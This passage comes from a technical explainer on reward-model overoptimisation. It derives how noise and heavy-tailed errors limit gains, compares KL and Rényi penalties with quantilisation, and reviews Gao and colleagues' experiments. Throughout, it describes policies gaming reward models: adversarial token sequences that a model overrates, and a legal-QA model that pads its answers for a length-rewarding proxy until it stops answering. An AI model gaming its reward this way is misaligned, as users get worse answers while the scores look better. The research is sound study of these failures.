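This theorem is about which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both score and divergence. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence near a target, since the policy can then gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its answers. A model with a limited context also has finitely many possible answers, so its scores are bounded and can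 resemble a heavy tail only over some range. Capping the rewards removes the problem but can create another when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

There is a reassuring counterpart for light-tailed, independent errors, in which true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. As stated, this result is too broad, because its definition of light tails includes Laplace noise. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With independent noise and normal true value, this moves the average true value to 1/β. But with Laplace noise of scale b, the rescaling is possible only if β is larger than b. At or below b, policies can improve the penalised score without limit,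 so there is no best policy. The average true value of the best policy therefore never exceeds 1/b, the same ceiling as under simple selection.

A different penalty can close the loophole. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that weigh large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The version of order 2 is log Σ π(y)²/π₀(y). In the example with tail 1/t³, it is about 11.5 for the first change and 16.1 for the second, so the penalty is now larger for the change that goes further out. They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in score, provided the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ, after rescaling. That allows many heavy tails but not power laws. In their training runs with artificially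 heavy-tailed rewards, the stand-in for true reward was also more stable under the Rényi penalty. The theorem limits only how far the score can inflate and doesn't guarantee that the policy improves.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, the small Pythia 1.4B-based model and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, to each score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the small model on random tokens and for Starling on the written texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

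Random samples provide little information about the far tail, so the study also included a direct search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extremely unlikely under the chat model. Using it for 1% of answers would raise the average score by about 0.02 but produce a divergence of more than 13. This is a far worse trade-off than the policies in the theorem achieve, although a stronger search might find a better exploit.

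More recent evidence suggests that the shape of a reward model's tail depends on which outputs the policy produces. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small language model to attack an open reward model from the Skywork family by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the resulting scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This doesn't establish heavy tails in the theorems' sense, because Laplace noise, which is light-tailed in that sense, also has a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The attack is also much less restricted than ordinary training. Still, the result suggests that developers can't assume a tail measured before optimisation will keep its shape afterwards.

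Both studies measured scores, which combine quality and error. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors are unlikely to be heavy-tailed, because equally extreme differences in quality would have to cancel them out. Measuring the errors directly would require knowing the true quality of each answer, including the very rare answers that matter most.

### Errors that depend on quality

Most of these results assume that errors are independent of true value. Under that assumption, better answers are always at least as likely to pass a threshold, so the answers that pass are on average no worse than a random one. Thomas and Kwa set this result as an exercise. It means that even catastrophic Goodhart only wastes the optimisation, without making answers worse on average.

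Real errors probably aren't independent of true value. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post gave the example of an AI-written research proposal that manipulates the expert judging it. The expert's judgement may be good for ordinary proposals but worthless for this one, so the error would not be random noise. Thomas and Kwa expect more ambitious plans to vary more in value and to be harder to evaluate.

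Gao and colleagues found that optimising hard against a reward model can reduce true reward. This shouldn't happen if the model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and the open reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors depend on quality, perhaps because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They can't rule out that the reward models in Gao's experiments had heavier tails than the open ones.

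Dependence does limited damage when true value and noise are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, if γ is the covariance between the two, the expected true value above a high threshold grows in proportion to the threshold with slope

(σ² + γ) / (σ² + τ² + 2γ).

When γ = 0, the slope equals the shrinkage factor. When γ = −τ², the slope is 1, which is the case of a well-fitted predictor whose scores are right on average. Assuming that true value varies more than noise keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when σ² = 1, τ² = 4 and γ = −1.5, so higher scores predict worse answers. This failure would be easy to spot because the relationship is a straight line, so the proxy would also get most ordinary comparisons wrong.

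The more troubling kinds of noise look harmless on ordinary answers. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the noise is normal with variance 4 for answers within one standard deviation of the average, and zero for better or worse answers. The noise averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, but an answer that scores 6 is more than 300,000 times as likely to be an overrated ordinary answer as one truly worth 6. They state that the average true value of top scorers goes to 0 as the score cutoff rises. The limit should be 1, because the best of the noisy answers need the least positive noise to reach a high score. Their point still holds, because the average would grow without limit if the noise were independent of quality.

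Selection can also do unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a proxy whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse answers. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value falls towards minus infinity, because the worst answers are the most likely to have an enormous error. Checking that a reward model is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad answers wouldn't rule out this failure.

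The rule that lighter tails are safer can fail. In a heavy-tailed example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, low-quality answers tend to have larger errors, and true value falls to its minimum as the score rises. It falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail, because large errors are then tied more closely to low quality. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, examines where such dependence between error and quality could come from. It distinguishes three causal structures that can make a proxy diverge from its goal when a learner ignores them. The simplest is a hidden factor that influences both the proxy and the goal.

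### Quantilisation

A developer who doesn't know the shape of the errors or how they depend on quality can stop short of the maximum. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that maximises its stock market winnings even if it causes a crash.

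*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defines a q-quantiliser as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy. With q = 1%, a developer would rank a language model's possible answers by score and draw one from the top 1%, weighted by how often the model produces them. The base distribution could also be a collection of human demonstrations. Carey's intuition is that people may forget to penalise some failures, but are unlikely to forget the ones they often commit themselves.

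The guarantee has a short proof. Let π₀(y) be the base probability of answer y, and h(y) its harm, which can be any quantity that is never negative. The quantiliser's probability π(y) is π₀(y)/q for answers inside the top fraction and zero for those outside it, with at most a partial increase for any answer on the boundary. So π(y) is never more than π₀(y)/q, and

Σ π(y) h(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y) h(y).

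A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one in a million of the base model's answers is disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 1% gives a disastrous answer at most once in 10,000. The proof requires no assumptions about the reward model, so the bound holds even when errors are heavy-tailed or depend on quality.

No method with the same guarantee can have a higher average score than the quantiliser. A policy that made any answer more than 1/q times as common as before would exceed the bound if that answer were the only harmful one. The quantiliser gives the top-scoring answers as much probability as this cap allows, so no policy within the cap has a higher average score. A KL penalty doesn't impose such a cap. In the earlier example, the first policy makes scores above 1,000 ten million times as common, yet its divergence is just 0.15.

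Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can win only if it is among the n draws, so it is at most n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. With n = 100, this bound is the same as for a quantiliser with q = 1%. If scores are normally distributed, the quantiliser's choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the best-of-100 winner averages 2.51.

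Quantilisation gives up the improvement that stricter selection might have brought. With normal noise of variance 1, a quantiliser with q = 1% picks answers with an average true value of 1.88, compared with 2.72 for the best of 10,000. A small q also doesn't guarantee a benefit. With the Cauchy noise from the table, the average true value falls from 0.55 for the top 25% to 0.33 for the top 10% and 0.03 for the top 1%. The best q therefore depends on the tail of the errors, which the developer doesn't know.

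The bound also depends on the quality of the base distribution, and it weakens quickly over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilises each of ten successive actions with q = 10% can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilisation as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

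## What a pairwise accuracy score implies about optimisation

Developers usually know a reward model's pairwise accuracy, but they rarely know how noisy the model is, let alone how its errors are distributed. If the noise is normal and independent of true value, the accuracy determines the shrinkage factor, and therefore how much true value a developer can expect to gain by selecting on the model's scores.

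### From accuracy to the shrinkage factor

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out this relationship for a test pair made of two independent draws from the possible answers to a prompt. Let D be the difference between the two true values and E the difference between the two noise terms. With σ² and τ² as the variances of true value and noise, D is normal with variance 2σ² and E is normal with variance 2τ². The reward model orders the pair correctly when D + E has the same sign as D. Wen and colleagues write the chance of this as

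accuracy = 1 − ∫ (1/(σ√π)) · e^(−x²/(4σ²)) · F(−x/(τ√2)) dx,

where x runs from zero to infinity and F(v) is again the chance that a standard normal draw falls below v. Some of the intermediate lines in their appendix contain slips, but the final formula is right. They call the equation too complex to solve analytically and plot a numerical solution instead.

The integral has a closed form, which can be derived using only an argument about angles. This derivation isn't from their paper. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives u = D/(σ√2) and v = E/(τ√2), so every test pair can be plotted as a point (u, v). Since u and v are independent standard normal variables, the points are equally dense in every direction from the origin, so the chance that a point lands in a wedge with its tip at the origin is the wedge's angle in radians divided by 2π.

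The first answer is truly better when u > 0, which is everything to the right of the vertical axis. It gets the higher score when σu + τv > 0, which is everything on one side of a sloping line through the origin. The angle θ between that line and the vertical axis satisfies tan θ = τ/σ. The reward model gets a pair wrong when the point lies between the line and the axis. That region consists of two opposite wedges, each with angle θ, so the chance of an error is 2θ/2π, or θ/π. Therefore

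accuracy = 1 − arctan(τ/σ)/π.

The shrinkage factor follows from a standard identity, cos²θ = 1/(1 + tan²θ). With tan θ = τ/σ, the right-hand side is σ²/(σ² + τ²), which is k. Since θ = π(1 − accuracy),

k = cos²(π(1 − accuracy)).

When true value and noise have equal variance, tan θ is 1 and θ is 45°. The two wedges then cover a quarter of the plane, so the accuracy is 75% and k is one half. The reward model in the earlier best-of-100 example would therefore be 75% accurate.

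The angle argument gives a result that statisticians usually call Sheppard's theorem, although Stieltjes proposed it earlier (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010, *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*). By this theorem, two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive with probability ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Here the variables are the difference in true value and the difference in score, and their correlation is √k. Doubling the probability, to include pairs where both differences are negative, gives the same accuracy as the wedges do.

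### How much of the possible gain is left

For choosing between reward models, the more useful number is √k, the share of a perfect selector's gain that the developer keeps. To see where it comes from, let m be the average of the highest of n standard normal draws. A perfect selector gains σm. The reward model's winner has an average score of √(σ² + τ²) · m, of which a fraction k is real. Dividing the real part by the perfect selector's gain gives

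k · √(σ² + τ²) · m / (σm) = √k.

The m cancels, so the reward model keeps the same share of the ideal gain for every n. Calculating that share therefore doesn't require m, which has no exact formula, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains.

| Pairwise accuracy | Noise SD / true SD | Shrinkage factor (k) | Share of ideal gain kept (√k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.08 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
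| 0.70 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Under these assumptions, accuracy is a very good guide to the gain from optimisation. A reward model with 75% accuracy is expected to keep 71% of the ideal gain, compared with 64% for a model with 72% accuracy. The less accurate model would need about 225 draws to match the gain the more accurate one achieves at n = 100. Extra accuracy helps most when accuracy is low. Each additional percentage point adds about three points to the share of the gain kept when accuracy is near 60%, but about one when it is near 90%.

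The proportional loss is the same for the tenth-best score as for the best. This follows from a result that David and Galambos proved and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates. When two normal variables have correlation ρ and someone ranks the draws by the first, then at every rank the second is on average ρ times as many standard deviations from its mean as the first is from its own.

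Plant breeders use the same relationship to predict how much a crop will improve. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives the response to selection as the selection intensity times the accuracy times the standard deviation of the breeding values. "Accuracy" there means the correlation between true and estimated breeding values, so a reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 75% would have an accuracy of 0.71 in a breeder's terms.

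The share is also the same for a policy optimised under a limit K on KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if gold rewards are normal, no policy within the limit can gain more than σ√(2K). The policy that maximises the average of a normally distributed score raises it by √(2K) standard deviations. If the noise is normal and independent, the average true value rises by √k times σ√(2K).

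### What the formula takes for granted

The table assumes that the noise is normal and independent. It also assumes that the test pairs are drawn at random from the policy the developer will optimise, that selection acts only through the proxy score, and that the labels are correct.

Test pairs often come from somewhere else, such as a benchmark that compares answers from several language models. If those models differ a lot in quality, the pairs are easier. The reward model with equal variances is 75% accurate on random pairs, but 92% accurate on pairs whose true values differ by exactly two standard deviations and only 64% accurate on pairs half a standard deviation apart. A developer who put the 92% into the formula would expect to keep 97% of the ideal gain, when the right figure is 71%.

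Averaging accuracy over prompts can hide how much of the ideal gain a reward model loses. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 95% on half the prompts and 55% on the other half, and true values vary equally on all of them. Its overall accuracy is 75%, but it keeps 99% of the ideal gain on the first half and 16% on the second, for an average of 57%. When accuracy varies like this, estimating the share kept from overall accuracy always gives too high a figure, because the share rises more and more slowly as accuracy increases. *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* gives a similar caveat for breeding: the breeders' equation strictly applies only within a single population in which the correlation is the same throughout.

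Best-of-n sampling meets the second assumption, because the score alone determines which of the n answers is chosen. Reinforcement learning may not, because some ways of raising the score are easier to learn than others. For example, if longer answers get undeserved reward, a policy may learn to write longer answers long before it learns to reason better. Most of its gain in score could then be noise, even if noise accounts for only half the variance among the starting policy's answers.

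Some evidence suggests that this difference between the two methods matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models performed on its benchmark, in best-of-n sampling, and in training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that were poorly matched to the policy, or had learned from prompts unlike those in the policy's training, scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged behind the others in PPO.

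Even for best-of-n, the share of the gain can't be quite constant across n. Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the gain from a reward model trained on M comparisons, which is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For M = 300,000 and p = 1/1,000, the limit is about 3.6 standard deviations, however hard the developer optimises. Their model assumes that comparisons carry no information about answers outside the data, but real reward models do generalise to new answers. Still, in their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward, a formula of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. A normal model of selection therefore seems a reasonable starting point, but a fixed accuracy probably doesn't guarantee a fixed share of the gain at very large n.

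Wrong labels usually make a reward model look worse than it is. Suppose annotators pick the truly better answer 80% of the time, and the reward model agrees with them on 70% of pairs. Read directly from the table, 70% means keeping 59% of the ideal gain. If the annotators' mistakes are equally likely on every pair and unrelated to the model's, the model's real accuracy a satisfies

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.7,

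so a is 83% and the share kept is 87%.

Mistakes are probably more common on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry formula also assumes. To model this, suppose annotators judge as if they too had a private score with normal noise. The correlation between the annotators' differences and the reward model's is then the product of their separate correlations with the true difference. The annotators' correlation is cos 36°, or 0.81, and the product is cos 54°, or 0.59. Dividing the product by the annotators' correlation gives a share of 73% for the reward model. The same 70% agreement can therefore correspond to quite different shares, even when the developer knows exactly how often annotators are wrong.

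Measured accuracy is too high when the reward model shares its annotators' mistakes. If annotators tend to prefer confident answers and the model learned this preference from them, it will tend to match their labels even when the confident answer is worse. A larger test set labelled by the same kind of annotators won't reveal the problem.

### The same accuracy with a different result

Better test data could in principle fix all of these problems, but it would not fix the assumption of normal noise. Even with random pairs, perfect labels and selection purely on the score, two reward models with the same accuracy can give opposite results.

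Let true values be normal with standard deviation 1. The first reward model has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.031, so its pairwise accuracy is 99%. The second scores 99% of answers exactly right and adds a bonus to the remaining 1%, which are chosen at random regardless of quality. Both the bonuses and the differences between them are far larger than any difference in quality between answers.

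The second model's accuracy is just over 99%. In 98.01% of test pairs, neither answer has a bonus, and the model gets all of these right. In the other 1.99%, at least one answer has a bonus and the bonuses alone determine the order, so the model is right half the time, which adds 0.995 percentage points.

In best-of-n sampling, the second model picks the answer with the highest true value if none of the n answers has a bonus, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ. Otherwise it picks the answer with the largest bonus. Bonuses are independent of quality, so that answer's true value is zero on average, the same as a random answer's. The expected true value of the model's pick is therefore 0.99ⁿ times that of a perfect selector's pick.

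The table compares these two models with a perfect selector and with a reward model that has normal noise and an accuracy of only 60%.

| Answers drawn (n) | Perfect selector | Normal noise, 99% accurate | Rare bonuses, 99% accurate | Normal noise, 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The model with rare bonuses does best when n is a little over 20, where its winner is worth about 1.53. Drawing more answers than that makes the result worse, because at least one of them is more likely to have a bonus. At n = 1,000 the winner is practically a random answer, and the reward model with 60% accuracy does far better.

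The variation in bonus size matters because, if all the bonuses were the same size, the model would still correctly rank the answers with bonuses among themselves. At n = 1,000, about ten answers would have bonuses, and the best of these would be worth about 1.5. Widely varying bonuses act like the heavy-tailed noise in the earlier limit theorems.

A selection test with small n would barely distinguish the two 99% models. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared ways of training reward models and found that the method with the best pairwise accuracy was also the best at choosing among four answers. This is mildly reassuring about accuracy, but it is weak evidence about what happens at n = 1,000, because at n = 4 even the model with rare bonuses would keep 96% of the ideal gain.

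### Why accuracy misses rare, large errors

The two models get equally many pairs wrong, but the model with rare bonuses makes worse mistakes. The model with small normal noise gets a pair wrong only when the two answers are almost equally good, and the true values in those pairs differ by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. The model with rare bonuses can get any pair wrong, and the average difference is 1.13 standard deviations, about forty times as large. Both models have the same accuracy score because accuracy counts every pair equally.

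Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, has the same property. Tau is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties accuracy is (1 + tau)/2. Xu and colleagues studied data in which a small fraction of points comes from a distribution with an enormous spread. The ordinary correlation coefficient moves all the way to the correlation among these outliers, however rare they are, while tau moves only slightly, in proportion to the fraction of outliers. Loh and Tan (2015), in *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation*, likewise show that the error of estimates based on tau grows linearly with the fraction of contaminated data, without assuming anything about the contamination.

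This robustness is useful when the outliers are faulty readings, but it is a drawback for a reward model because optimisation selects the outlying answers.

The ordinary correlation between score and true value would reveal the bonuses, but it would also predict their effect poorly. If the bonuses have a root-mean-square size of 100, the correlation is about 0.1. Multiplying the ideal gain by 0.1, as the normal model suggests, predicts a winner worth 0.15 at n = 10, but the real figure is 1.39. At n = 1,000 it predicts 0.32, but the real figure is nearly zero. The share of the ideal gain that this reward model keeps depends on n, so no single number can describe it.

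An accuracy of 99% is unrealistically high for most reward models, but a lower accuracy makes the problem harder to spot. If the model with equal variances and an accuracy of 75% also gave huge, varying bonuses to one answer in a thousand, its accuracy would fall to 74.95%. A developer could not detect this drop on a test set of 1,000 pairs, because chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 1.4 points in either direction. Yet the average true value of the model's best-of-1,000 winner would fall from 2.29 to 0.84. Someone who read a few of the winning answers would probably notice the problem at once, but the test set contains only about two answers with bonuses.

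If a reward model mistakenly gives bonuses to a fraction q of answers, best-of-n keeps (1 − q)ⁿ of the gain it would otherwise have had, or about 37% at n = 1/q. To keep 90% of the gain at n = 1,000, these errors would have to affect no more than about one answer in 10,000. A developer would need a test set of many thousands of answers to see one such error.

Accuracy can also understate how well a reward model selects answers. A reward model might rank the best 10% of answers in exactly the right order, above everything else, and order the rest at random. It would get every pair that includes a top answer right, which is 19% of pairs, and half of the remaining 81%. Its accuracy would be 59.5%, so most developers would reject it. But a sample of 100 answers nearly always includes at least one from the top 10%, so its best-of-100 winner would be worth 2.51, the same as a perfect selector's.

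Pairwise accuracy is an average over typical pairs of answers, while optimisation selects the answers with the highest scores. The answer chosen by best-of-100 sampling usually falls in the top 1% of the reward model's scores. Among 10,000 random test pairs, only about one has both answers in that range.

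## What happens to true reward when a reward model is optimised

Optimising a policy against a reward model nearly always raises the score, but it may not improve the answers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure overoptimisation, optimising a proxy past the point where the gold reward stops rising or begins to fall.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project in training language models on human feedback. They treated this model's score as the gold reward. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies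 had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller proxies because they did little better than guessing.

They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and, separately, PPO. The optimisation used only the proxy's scores, but they also recorded the gold reward along the way. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

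At first both scores rose. Then the gold reward levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One sample question is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a muddled sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than "A sponge". A single question is much noisier than the average over many, but this one shows that the gold model also makes mistakes. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it doesn't capture any further gap between the gold model and what people want.

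### The two curves

Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They estimated the divergence during training for PPO and calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n sampling.

Describe each answer by u, the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score lower. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has u below some value v only if all n do, which has probability vⁿ. The winner's density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which best-of-n sampling changes the probability of an answer. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among winners:

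KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n among winners.

This derivation ignores the possibility of drawing the same answer more than once. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that, in general, the formula is only an upper limit on the true divergence. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. This condition plausibly holds for long answers, but often fails for questions with one-word answers.

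The fitted curves for the gold reward R are

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, α is the initial slope and β determines how quickly the curve bends down.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). Substituting this back gives the height of the peak:

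R = α · α/(2β) − β · α²/(4β²) = α²/(4β).

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), which a figure caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum gold score. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws to reach. The gold reward there is 1.25 standard deviations above the starting policy. The curve returns to zero at d = 5, but that is a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion draws. With these coefficients, a developer using best-of-n could easily go past the peak but would never lose the whole gain.

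For reinforcement learning, the gold reward curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β times d. The gold reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice the peak's distance for best-of-n. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the curve can't be right very near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope there finite, but the predictions at large distances were much worse.

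The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6. When they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, the curve predicted the gold reward well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rises almost in proportion to d but bends slightly.

Larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy size, and only β shrank as the proxies grew.

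Divergence grows with log n in best-of-n. Under PPO without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and PPO needed far more of it to reach the same gold reward. Some of this divergence may have nothing to do with quality. For example, a policy that learned to begin every answer with the same harmless word would move away from its starting point without its answers getting better or worse. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy score instead. PPO began with a larger gap between the two scores, but its gold reward peaked higher.

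### What noise can explain

In the X + Z model with normal noise, harder selection always raises the true value, so the fall in gold reward must have some other cause.

The model predicts the early part of the curve quite well. For every n from 10 to 10,000, the largest of n standard normal draws averages between 1.30 and 1.34 times d. If true value and noise both have variance 1, the winning score rises by roughly 1.9 per unit of d and its true value by roughly 0.9. Both are almost straight lines, so normal noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly but doesn't make it level off or fall.

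Gao and colleagues interpret α this way. They treat the regressional effect as the difference between the slopes of proxy score and gold reward, which both start out roughly proportional to d. They attribute β mostly to extremal failures, which occur outside the reward model's training range. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy can then go far beyond the length at which extra words help. On this reading, larger proxies have a smaller β because they remain accurate further from their training data.

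The two effects may not separate this neatly. In the earlier example of a reward model that gives huge bonuses to 1% of answers, the noise is independent of quality and no answer is outside the training range. Yet the true value rises and then falls as n increases, so a fitted curve would have a positive β. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise that breaks their assumptions could cause the fall. They also expect causal failures to look like regressional ones in their data. For example, if longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are longer, selecting for length adds words without information, which would reduce α.

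The reinforcement learning curve has a more basic problem, because its α depends on the unit of divergence. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies d by about 1.2, and log(1.2d) is log d plus a constant, so part of β moves into α. A real division between two kinds of error couldn't depend on the choice of units. The best-of-n curve doesn't have this problem, and the regressional reading of its α is a reasonable approximation. But α and β are best treated as descriptions of a curve, and the causes have to be inferred from them.

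Independent noise can't make the selected answers worse than random ones, so a gold reward below the starting policy's would mean that the errors are related to quality. The fitted curve does eventually fall below zero, but in the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2 this happens only after 200 billion draws.

### Data, policy size and KL penalties

More comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Repeating the same comparisons didn't help much. Random guessing has a validation loss (the average Bradley–Terry penalty on held-out pairs) of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686, and going through them four times reduced it only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

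Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in 2026 by training proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, running best-of-n up to n = 8,192, and recording the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any n. This peak rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in log M fits almost as well (it explains 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for the square root), so the square root is uncertain there. For the two larger sizes, the square root fits significantly better.

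Either way, extra data has sharply diminishing returns. Under their formula for the maximum gain, increasing the earlier example's 300,000 comparisons tenfold would raise the limit only from 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations. They recommend that the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. With the original 300,000, the allowed divergence would be about 5.7, or best-of-800, although a developer would struggle to measure what fraction of answers is relevant. Their theory explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls afterwards.

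Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold reward was nearly the same. Because the comparison covers only two sizes, it is weak evidence that larger policies exploit a reward model no faster than smaller ones. The researchers also warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow this pattern.

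Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which stopping early would achieve just as well. This fits the theorem that a limit on KL divergence need not limit the damage from errors. However, the researchers caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Their data also bear on whether a test on held-out pairs predicts the result of optimisation. They guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well, whether the loss came from a large model with little data or a small model with a lot. Validation loss is more informative than accuracy in one respect, because it penalises a confident mistake more than a narrow one. Comparing loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000 gave what they call weak evidence for their guess. But the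 proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so their errors probably had similar distributions. The result is therefore little evidence about reward models whose errors are distributed differently.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Other groups have reproduced the rise and fall with different models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found it with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped, to approximate how often human annotators disagree. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same pattern for OPT models under PPO, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n sampling.

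True reward doesn't always rise at the start of optimisation. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer legal yes-or-no questions, using a hand-written proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The proxy had no connection with correctness. Its score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none) stayed close to zero.

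Although that line was flat, the share of correct answers on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers. The answer was supposed to come at the end, but the proxy rewarded length, so the model usually reached its 256-token limit before giving one. Wrong answers also fell, from 40% to about 4%, so the average true reward on these questions dropped only from 0.10 to about 0.04. Someone who looked only at that average would have missed most of the damage, so the choice of gold measure matters too.

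### Fresh labels during training

If reward models fail because the policy moves away from their training data, developers could try to fix this by collecting new comparisons as it moves. In iterated training, they optimise the policy for a while, have people compare its new answers, train a new reward model and continue.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict how much this would help. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k rounds of length d/k. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

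k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

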